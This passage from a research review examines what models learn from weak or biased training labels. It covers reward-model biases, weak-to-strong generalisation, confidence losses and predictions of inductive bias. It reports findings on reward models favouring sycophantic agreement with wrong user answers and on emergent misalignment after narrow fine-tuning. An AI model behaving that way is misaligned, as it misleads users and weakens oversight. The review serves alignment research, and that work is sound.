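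A second test used training data on which the rule did worse than chance. A model that had learned to use probability should have learned from this data to prefer improbable text, so its accuracy should have been high where the rule's was low. Instead, the correlation between the two accuracies disappeared but didn't become negative. Clymer and colleagues don't consider this decisive either, because many of these datasets were narrow and the right responses often repeated the same words, which gave the model an easier cue.

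Among models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on the extreme shifts but, on average, no more accurate on the shifts that separated instruction-following from its rivals. The larger models' errors also overlapped more with the rule's errors.

### Features that are common in pretraining

Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning favours features that are common in the pretraining data. The internet contains a lot of text by helpful or agreeable people, so a model may easily learn to score responses by how well they fit such a persona. These responses would also be probable, which would explain the correlation even if the model doesn't use probability itself. In this account, a salient feature is one that is frequent in pretraining, rather than one with high variance in the activations.

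They call their evidence for this weak. They reached the explanation mainly by casting doubt on the alternatives, and they didn't measure how often any feature occurs in the pretraining data. Probes can separate truth from probability by using negated statements, but it is harder to separate a persona from the probability of its words.

Later studies provide some evidence that reward models score familiar text higher. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" On this question, eight of the ten models gave higher scores to more frequent English words. After controlling for the fact that positive words are more frequent in general, the effect remained in five models for this question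 and in eight when the question asked for the "worst" thing.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, kept the preference data and training settings the same and varied only the original model. Reward models built on Llama 3.2 ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while those built on Gemma 2 ranked words about love and relationships higher. The probabilities that the two original models gave these words differed in the same way. The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised, and closing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after training on that many pairs.

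This is better evidence that pretraining influences what a reward model learns, because the labels cannot explain the difference. It doesn't show whether the influence comes from the probability of the words or from a broader feature such as a persona, since both would raise the same scores. The experiments also mostly used one-word answers, and preference data may contain few direct comparisons between "freedom" and "love".

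Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the preference data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how typical a response is of one language model compared with nine others. This typicality's correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Some correlations were negative, meaning that a familiar style sometimes went with a lower reward. Because the measure subtracts how probable a response is in general, it cannot test the simpler rule that Clymer and colleagues studied.

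Emergent misalignment is a similar case outside reward models. A model fine-tuned on bad advice in one field could learn either to give bad advice only in that field or to behave badly in general. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that ordinary fine-tuning leads to the general solution, although a model can learn the narrow one with an added penalty in the loss. The general solution had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also achieved a lower loss on the fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned it because it was more salient or because it fit the data better.

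The hypothesis can be tested directly by changing how often a behaviour occurs in pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did this with models trained from scratch in an artificial world of 96 combinations of subject and task. Each task had two variants. After training the models to use the first variant everywhere, the researchers briefly trained them on the second in a single combination and measured how far the second variant spread to the others. Its share of the pretraining data made little difference for an easy task, but for a hard one, raising that share from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect in the trained combination.

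A larger experiment had less success. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, or badly, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The documents shifted the model's answers to questions about similar scenarios, but neither set had a significant average effect in tests where the model acted as an agent. The 340 million tokens may have been too few, and the later training rewarded correct solutions in subjects such as mathematics and coding rather than agreement with ambiguous preference labels. Still, making a behaviour more common in the training text does not guarantee that a model will generalise it widely.

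### Using a direction instead of fine-tuning

Clymer and colleagues also tested whether other methods would pick out instruction-following more reliably than fine-tuning. For this they selected 15 of the hardest shifts and measured improvement over the probability rule,

(S − Z) / T,

where Z is the rule's accuracy on the test data. A method that matched the model's estimated capability on every shift would score 48 points.

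The best method, Mass Mean Shift, scored 12. It takes the difference in means between good and bad responses, using only the parts of the network that best separate the training pairs. LoRA fine-tuning and CCS each scored 4. On test data of the same kind as the training data, LoRA was more accurate than Mass Mean Shift (94% compared with 86%), so accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to which method would generalise better.

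Mass Mean Shift was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Nearly two thirds of its lead over LoRA in the detailed results comes from the shift that reverses length, where LoRA chose the shorter response almost every time and Mass Mean Shift was right about 60% of the time. The improvement is clear, but it mostly reflects a weaker length bias, and the method is far from following instructions reliably.

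### Preference data that fit several features

In ordinary preference data, the rival features seldom match the labels as closely as length does in that shift. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used preference dataset and four reward models trained on it. When only one response in a pair had the feature in question, people had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time and the response formatted as a list 65.5% of the time.

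The researchers then rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. For jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. A feature that fits the labels only slightly better than chance can therefore have a large influence, which suggests that fit alone doesn't determine what a reward model learns. Jargon may also accompany other qualities people prefer, such as detail. The human judgements covered only 100 pairs per feature.

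More recent reward models have similar problems. Fein and colleagues tested five, four of them close to the state of the art, and found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. When the user suggested wrong answers to questions that each model otherwise answered correctly, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

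Removing a single direction from the activations reduced the bias against doubt in all five models. The same approach failed to correct excessive agreement with the user, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right. Corrections can also go too far, as in the newer models, which had been trained on data selected to discourage long answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that penalising length can lead training to exploit other features instead, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

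Theorems and experiments in *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* (2026) suggest that common preference training methods make a model value every feature that correlates with true quality in the training data, even with error-free labels and unlimited data. A label shows which response is better but not why, and the loss keeps falling as the difference between the two responses' scores grows, so any feature that usually favours the better response can help reduce the loss.

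The proposed remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses and label each response as better equally often. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for such a pair is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is smallest when d = 0. If one response is longer but no better, a model that values length will give the two different scores and incur a higher loss. In an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training on such ties made the model rely less on irrelevant features. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) develops the method further by choosing the ties that most affect this reliance.

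Unlike adding negated statements or reversing length, training on pairs of equally good responses doesn't require anyone to name the rival feature first, as long as that feature varies within the pairs. But someone has to recognise that the two responses are equally good. A weak supervisor who is impressed by confidence might call a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one a tie, and training on that pair would teach the model to ignore the difference in correctness.

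## Fine-tuning on weak labels with different kinds of error

Clymer and colleagues trained their reward models on labels that were mostly right. In OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong study, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large language models on smaller models' labels, many of which were wrong. Because fine-tuning changes the large models' weights, this study is the closest test of what weak labels teach a model, although the models are now about three years old.

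The models all had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, but their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.

| Task | Typical PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 yes–no language tasks | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
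| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Preferences between ChatGPT replies | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, so they had not copied the labels perfectly. But they did much worse than models trained on correct labels, partly because they copied their supervisors' mistakes.

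### Better at first, then worse

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising individual examples can't explain the fall. It was learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that also applied to new examples.

Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. When Burns and colleagues used the weak labels to decide when to stop on the language tasks, they gained only about a third of those 15 points.

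The thousand statements show how the rise and fall can happen. When the labels matched the person's opinion H and truth was twice as strong in the activations, the difference in means followed the truth and least squares followed H. Gradient descent starts along the difference in means and ends at the least-squares solution, so the probe's agreement with the truth drops from 100% to 75% during training. We expect the same in a student whenever the right answer is more prominent but the supervisor's opinion fits the labels better.

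The amount of data also matters. In an experiment with small artificial networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples fitted its labels perfectly but was only about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000 examples, it became more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training continued.

### How much do students copy?

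Burns and colleagues measured copying by agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of yes–no questions right, and its student agrees with it on 95% of those and 40% of the others. Overall agreement is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 78.5%.

A student that answered everything correctly would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor 70% of the time. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the students shared some of its errors.

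Surprisingly, larger students shared fewer of the errors in their weak labels, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, mistakes included, and the researchers had trained it to do so. They suggest that it is hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of other pretrained models, at least with limited data. This would also explain why dropout, stronger weight decay and LoRA, which should all make copying errors harder, brought no significant improvement.

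On a yes–no question, however, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. The finding therefore means only that larger students were more accurate on the questions their supervisors got wrong. Some shared errors may also occur because the questions are hard for both models. To isolate copying, one could fine-tune a model of the same size as the student on correct labels and count only the errors that the weakly trained student makes and this model does not.

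### Equal error rates, unequal results

Burns and colleagues first used probes to test whether the kind of error matters. They took one model's activations for a set of science questions. The student was a linear probe on all the entries of each activation, and the supervisors were probes on only the first few. The student could copy any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining entries a weight of zero.

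This student hardly improved on its supervisors. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as a supervisor's. The student trained on these became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that read 300 entries. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor, so it had averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

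Random errors average out because they have no relation to the text. If each label flips with probability ε, the average label is 1 − 2ε for true statements and −(1 − 2ε) for false ones. At ε = 0.25, this halves the signal from truth and from every rival, so their order stays the same. The table shows the result for T and H, which agree on 75% of the thousand statements.

| Labels | T matches labels | H matches labels | Least-squares weights for T and H |
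|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with 25% random errors | 75% | 62.5% | 0.5 and 0 |
| Copy of H | 75% | 100% | 0 and 1 |

The 25% error rate in both rows determines only how well truth fits the labels. A rival feature can fit them better if the errors follow a pattern that the student can represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general form of this result for linear students.

The researchers then fine-tuned students on the language tasks with six sets of labels that all had the same error rate. One set came from the weak supervisor. To make the others, they flipped correct labels:

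- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- where that model was most confident and correct

PGR differed widely between these sets. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With the weak supervisor's errors, they often improved and then got worse, and with errors on the longest prompts they got worse much sooner.

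The labels in that last set fit the rule "give the right answer unless the prompt is long", though length alone need not predict them. This rule is an exclusive or of truth and length, like the one that let CCS find "Banana". A candidate feature can therefore agree with truth on most inputs and reverse it on a recognisable minority.

The two sets based on confidence raise a different issue, because statements a model is confident about contribute more to the truth signal. Suppose three quarters of the statements score +1 or −1 on the truth direction and the rest score +3 or −3. The next table shows half the difference in means along that direction when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

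| Where the errors fall | Calculation | Truth signal |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 | 1.5 |
| Low-scoring statements | 0.50 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 | 1.0 |
| Random statements | 0.5 × 1.5 | 0.75 |
| High-scoring statements | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 | 0 |

In the last row, a difference-in-means probe gets no signal from truth, even though 75% of its labels are correct, so any rival feature with a signal would outweigh truth. The numbers are invented, but common misconceptions could produce a similar result, because a capable model may be confident of the right answer to a question that most of its human supervisors get wrong.

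### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answer trivial to copy by ending every prompt with it, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

This experiment resembles the one in which Alice's stated opinion misled CCS, except that here the researchers fine-tuned the model and the labels always matched the opinion. Because the opinion was both easy to read and a perfect fit to the labels, we can't tell from this test which advantage mattered more. Researchers could find out by making the opinion match the labels only as often as the truth does.

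Future models may be more prone to such copying if, as the researchers expect, they represent human behaviour prominently. A human supervisor's errors could then be easy to imitate even when the prompt contains no opinion, and the results from the GPT-4 family would be too optimistic.

Pretraining may also have helped the students, since people discuss many of the test topics online. Burns and colleagues checked this with images. They trained a linear probe on labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, using a newer vision model that had been pretrained without labels. The probe reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen the task in pretraining, at least when the student is a probe.

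### More decodable, but still wrong

Fine-tuning on weak labels can make the right answer easier to decode from a model's activations, even if the model's own answers remain less accurate than the decoded ones. Burns and colleagues showed this by training linear probes with correct labels on the final activations, before and after fine-tuning. They averaged accuracy over some of the language tasks.

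| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with correct labels on the original model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The middle figure is 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest, and noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly trained students' own answers. So the final activations held information about the right answer that the output didn't fully reflect.

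A likely reason is that fine-tuning strengthens features that help predict the labels, and the right answer predicts most of them. The output layer also gives weight to features that predict the supervisor's mistakes. A new probe trained on correct labels can use the features that track the right answer and ignore those that predict the mistakes. The researchers cite similar findings by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, whose models gave very biased answers after training on biased data but still represented the intended concept well.

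The probe still requires correct labels. A supervisor could label easy questions and hope that the probe also works on hard ones, but this failed for the probes on lists of cities. The rival may also have become more decodable, but the researchers didn't measure how well a probe could recover the supervisor's answers. Some of the gain may have come from the model adapting to the format of the task. A control with random labels could test this.

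On the preference task, the researchers tried to make the right concept more salient without using labels. They first fine-tuned the models to predict the text of the conversations, including replies that people had rejected, and then trained them on weak preference labels. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. This is some evidence that salience matters in fine-tuning, but the researchers inferred the change in salience rather than measuring it in the activations.

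### Rewarding a student for its own opinion

The most successful method on the language tasks was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own current answers. If f is the student's probability for "true" and f_w is the supervisor's, the loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch becomes 1. The weight α rises from 0 to its maximum during the first fifth of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

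The loss is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂, where f_w is the supervisor's probability and f̂ is the student's own probability rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.6, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.2. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes the student up towards 0.8 and makes it more confident in its disagreement with the supervisor.

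At this value of α, the target is at least 0.75 for every statement that the student rounds to 1 and at most 0.25 for every other statement, regardless of the supervisor's label. A weak label can therefore no longer directly reverse the student's answer on the example it labels. Weak labels influence the student mainly during the first fifth of training, when α is still small.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, and stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points instead of 15. In a few cases, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with their supervisor. However, small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with ordinary training.

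The formula for the confidence loss doesn't refer to truth, so the loss should strengthen any feature that the student already follows. In the thousand statements with b = 3a, the probe follows H on all 250 conflicts from the first step. If the student did the same, the confidence loss would push it further towards H, even on the 175 conflicts where the weak label agrees with the truth. The good results on the language tasks suggest that the student usually favoured the right answer early in training on those tasks. With the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the confidence loss raised average PGR only to 0.046.

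The threshold also depends on knowing what share of the answers are "true". Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, and simpler confidence losses gave negative results on very unbalanced data. If a small but unknown share of requests were harmful, someone would first have to estimate that share, probably from the weak labels.

### Confidence with a known rival

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tests weak labels on images with a known rival feature. In one dataset, the task was to classify birds, and the background matched the kind of bird in 95% of the original training images. The other 5% are the conflict set. The supervisor and student were both pretrained vision models, and the researchers trained only their final classifiers, so the results are closer to probing than to full fine-tuning.

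When the supervisor had learned from images whose backgrounds rarely conflicted with the correct label, students outperformed it if their own images had the same small share of conflicts. Raising that share to 50% in the students' images reduced the improvement. Conflict examples had helped truth probes on negated statements, but those examples were correctly labeled. A supervisor that relies on the background mislabels many of the added images. If it used only the background, 95% of its labels would be correct in the original mix and 50% in the balanced one.

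Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Even with a rival feature present, this retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons across four datasets. It also raised accuracy on the worst-performing group, by a relative 21% on the bird images.

Part of the benefit seems to have come from discarding conflict examples. When the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced, the confident subset left out a larger share of them. This removed many bad labels, but also the examples that best distinguish birds from backgrounds. A student that already relied on the background would have fewer examples left to correct it.

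### Harmlessness, fairness and newer models

The most direct replication on harmlessness used small, old models. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models to choose the less harmful of two replies. Students learned more from better supervisors, and with longer training their accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2, which scored 90.95%.

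Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the weak labels. But if GPT-2-XL had copied those labels perfectly, the two models would have been equally accurate, so it must also have made errors of its own, perhaps by memorising individual labels. The experiment also provides little evidence about seriously flawed labels, because the supervisor was right nine times out of ten.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, a second paper by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the loss, which gives more weight to the supervisor's high-confidence predictions when training the student. This worked better than the standard loss in most settings. It should help more when the supervisor's wrong predictions have low confidence than when they have high confidence.

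Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether other desirable properties improve along with accuracy. Their main experiments used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to supervise a student with 410 million. With ordinary weak labels, the student was more robust than its supervisor to changes of style and to text altered to mislead it. Fairness, measured on census data as the difference between the shares of men and women classified as high earners, was about the same in both models.

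The student became fairer than its supervisor only when the researchers penalised the difference between men and women in both models. We would expect this if the supervisor relied on sex in a systematic way that the student could represent. But correct labels can also differ between men and women, so an unchanged difference doesn't prove that the student copied errors.

Whether labels apply to single tokens or whole documents may also matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained classifiers on a weaker model's labels. The token classifiers outperformed the weaker model, but the document classifiers did not.

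Ordinary training on weak labels still recovers little of the performance gap in newer language models. In their 2026 experiments with AI research agents, Wen and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Most of their baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2 on chat preferences, mathematics and code. The chat task is closest to honesty or harmlessness, but its labels reflect many qualities of a reply at once.

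Several of the agents' better methods rely on information from the student itself, as the confidence loss does. One method, which had a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences, favors examples whose weak label is predictable from the student's activations and matches the labels of similar examples. This should filter out random errors, but a systematic error that the student represents well would get through.

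Another method reached 0.78 by estimating where the supervisor tends to be wrong and correcting its labels with the original student's preferences. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels, at least when the researchers asked for them as a single letter.

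## Predicting which feature fine-tuning will use

Most explanations so far came after researchers had seen the results. If researchers could use measurements taken before training to predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use, they could correct the training data first. This would help most with weak labels, because people may be unable to check the trained model's answers on the questions that matter.

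### Measuring how easily a model can extract a feature

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt at such a prediction. It concerns grammar, and most of its models date from 2018 and 2019. The paper begins with a puzzling result from BERT, an early language model. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two contain the same words. Yet word overlap pointed to the wrong label in 10% of the training examples that had it, and probes can recover a more reliable feature, who did what to whom, from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

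Lovering and colleagues distinguish a target feature, which always gives the right label, from a spurious feature, which usually accompanies the target in training. They proposed that one can predict which feature fine-tuning will use from both how easily the model can extract each one and how many training examples separate them.

They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send a feature's values to someone who already has the texts. The sender transmits the values in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same classifier on everything sent so far and use it to predict the next block. If the classifier gives a value probability p, sending that value takes −log₂ p bits, so a feature that the classifier learns from few examples takes few bits to send.

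Suppose there are 1,000 values. For an easy feature, the classifier guesses on the first 100, at one bit each, and then gives every correct value a probability of 0.99. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145 ≈ 113 bits. For a harder feature, it guesses on the first 500, for a total of about 507 bits. Both classifiers end up equally accurate, so comparing their final accuracy would not show the difference. If the easy feature is spurious and the hard one is the target, the relative ease of extracting the target is MDL(spurious)/MDL(target) = 113/507 ≈ 0.22.

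Lovering and colleagues trained all the weights of the language model along with their classifiers. This makes their measurement closer to a small trial of fine-tuning than to ordinary probing, which reads fixed activations.

The researchers built 20 pairs of features from three rules of English grammar. In one pair, the target is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has the spurious feature without the target, so it separates the two. The basic training set had 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. They then varied the share of separating sentences in the training data from 0% to 50%, and recorded the smallest share at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99).

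The table gives the rank correlation of that share with ease of extraction across the 20 pairs. The correlation is negative because a model needs fewer separating examples when the target feature is relatively easy to extract or the spurious feature is hard to extract.

| Model | Correlation with MDL(spurious)/MDL(target) | Correlation with MDL(spurious) alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 |
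| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Small network without language-model pretraining | −0.58 | −0.49 |

Models learned the target feature when it was easier than the spurious one, even if no training example separated the two. When the target was much harder, they kept using the spurious feature until a large share of the examples contradicted it.

For most of these models, much of the predictive power came from the spurious feature, so a researcher has to know what the rival is before making a prediction. Lovering and colleagues also note that they had not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. One could test this by first training a model on another task that makes a feature easier to extract. Each correlation covers only 20 pairs, each with a single rival, and the target always fits the labels perfectly, whereas the truth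 doesn't fit weak labels perfectly.

### From grammar to harm

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with GPT-2 and reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. The model received a reward for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the target feature and negatively if it did not. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. When the two features always coincided in training, models received higher rewards on prompts with only one of them if the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets again required more training examples with only one of the features. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, these examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model ignored the spurious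 feature. Results were mixed on prompts that had only the target, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which training had failed to produce a good policy.

No published study seems to have repeated this test with truth or harm labels on a current language model. The 2026 study of 663 feature pairs in Qwen3-1.7B is the closest in design. Its measure of a feature's strength in the activations predicted the behavior of probes much better than that of fine-tuned models. MDL might predict fine-tuning better because it involves fine-tuning the whole model, but testing this would require a comparison on the same pairs.

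Probe accuracy may be a poor guide to which feature fine-tuning will use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that least squares without a penalty amplifies low-variance directions that happen to correlate with a feature. In a toy model and in Llama-2-7B, a moderate penalty produced directions that changed the model's behaviour more faithfully, but a large penalty made them worse again. If fine-tuning also favours high-variance directions, an accurate probe trained without a penalty could make a low-variance feature look like a strong candidate.

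Larger models also have the problem that BERT had. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models of about 8 billion parameters and Llama-3-70B use word frequency to judge whether one sentence implies another, and that fine-tuning on such judgements makes them rely on it more. Frequency helps because many of these inferences go from a specific word to a more general one, as from "sprint" to "move", and general words tend to be more common. The study doesn't test whether a measurement before fine-tuning would have predicted the increase.

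The most relevant test on harm concerns emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on data such as risky financial advice. For unrelated test questions, they took the models' activations from before fine-tuning, projected them onto 150 random directions and squared the results. A regression on these numbers explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the models' answers were after fine-tuning.

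The regression predicts where a model will misbehave, but not which feature it has learned. It also isn't strictly a forecast, because Zhang and colleagues needed harmlessness scores from after training to fit it. The training data mattered too, since the narrow datasets did not all produce nearly the same pattern across questions. Measuring how much the activations of the training prompts and a test prompt overlap before training is simpler and may be more useful for forecasting. When they overlapped more, fine-tuning tended to shift them in more similar directions.

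Researchers could also put the training examples in a prompt and see how the model generalises from them, which takes far less compute than fine-tuning. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which studies how political leanings spread from apparently harmless data, reports that prompting indicates how many other topics the effect will reach, while fine-tuning makes the effect larger and extreme answers more likely. But Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models often generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information, so a prompt could suggest a broad lesson that fine-tuning would not teach.

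Human intuition about associations isn't reliable either. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one trained to prefer coastal sports teams and the other southern ones. The copies' political answers changed in similar ways, without the expected liberal and conservative shifts. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly is still contested as of November 2026.

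### A theory with three mixtures of groups

For weak labels there is also a mathematical theory. Liu and colleagues, whose bird images showed how a known rival affects weak-to-strong training, derive the error of a student and its weak teacher when each learns from a different mixture of groups. Their standard example is telling cows from camels. Most cows in the pictures stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, and these form the majority group. The minority group consists of animals on untypical backgrounds. Its share can differ between three sets of data:

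- η_ℓ is its share of the labelled data, on which the teacher trains.
- η_u is its share of the unlabelled data, which the teacher labels for the student.
- η_t is its share of the test data.

The teacher and student are linear models on fixed features. Both have the core features that determine the right answer, and combinations of core and group features, so both could express the correct rule exactly. The teacher makes errors only because its labels are limited in number and contain random noise. With unlimited labelled data, it would be right about both groups, however rare the minority was.

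The teacher's expected squared error is

E_T = c [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² D_T].

Here c is the variance of the label noise times the ratio of core dimensions to labelled examples. The teacher represents the group in p_T − 1 dimensions, and each adds to the error because the teacher has more weights to estimate. D_T is the squared distance between the two groups' averages in the teacher's features, divided by the variance within each group. A regression is most reliable near the average of its training data, so the error grows as the test mixture moves away from the labelled one.

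The student's error is simplest if its group features have nothing in common with the teacher's:

E_S = c [1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² D_T + ν(p_T − 1)(p_S + (η_t − η_u)² D_S)].

The 1 represents noise in the core features, which the student inherits from the teacher. The term with (η_u − η_ℓ)² arises because the teacher labels a different mixture from the one it learned on. The last term is the student's own estimation error. In it, p_S and D_S are the student's versions of p_T and D_T, and ν is the ratio of core dimensions to unlabelled examples. This error grows with the squared difference between the test and unlabelled shares, because the student is also less reliable on mixtures that differ from its training mixture. With enough unlabelled data, ν and the whole last term approach zero.

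If the student and teacher represent the groups in similar ways, the student inherits more of the teacher's noise. The difference between the groups' shares of the test data and of the unlabelled data then matters even with unlimited data, in proportion to how much the two models' representations overlap. A student that represented the groups exactly as its teacher does would gain nothing.

The next table gives the errors, in units of c, for unlimited unlabelled data, a balanced test set (η_t = 0.5), p_T = 2 and D_T = 25. At this D_T, the group averages lie five standard deviations apart.

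| η_ℓ | η_u | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 7.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 7.06 | 6.06 |

With equal shares and plentiful unlabelled data, the student beats its teacher as long as the two represent the groups differently. In the second row it does worse, and collecting more unlabelled examples of the same kind can't help. Liu and colleagues show that, for these shares, the student fails whenever D_T is greater than 12.5(p_T − 1), which is 12.5 here. If unlabelled data are limited to ten examples per core dimension (ν = 0.1) and the student has p_S = 2 and D_S = 25, its error in the second row rises by 0.1 × (2 + 0.16 × 25) = 0.6.

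The last two rows contradict the usual advice to balance the data, because a teacher trained on few minority examples labels them unreliably. The best minority share in the unlabelled data is close to the share in the labelled data when the models' group features overlap little, but the two can differ more as the overlap grows.

Experiments on four image datasets, with ten pairs of pretrained vision models for each, mostly matched the theory. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, raising the minority share of the unlabelled data increased the student's advantage in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases. When the teacher's data were unbalanced, raising the minority share of the unlabelled data to one half reduced that advantage in 32 of 40. The researchers trained only the final classifiers, in line with the theory's assumptions.

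The remedy retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident, and doesn't require group labels. The loss on each example is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the student assigns to the weak label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student assigns a probability of 1% has about 4% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, so weak labels that contradict a confident student have little effect on it.

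Removing the parts of the method one at a time showed that selecting confident examples mattered more than replacing cross-entropy. With an unbalanced teacher and balanced unlabelled data, using all the examples instead of the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Going back to cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. On the bird images, the method also improved accuracy more than the confidence loss from the original weak-to-strong study did.

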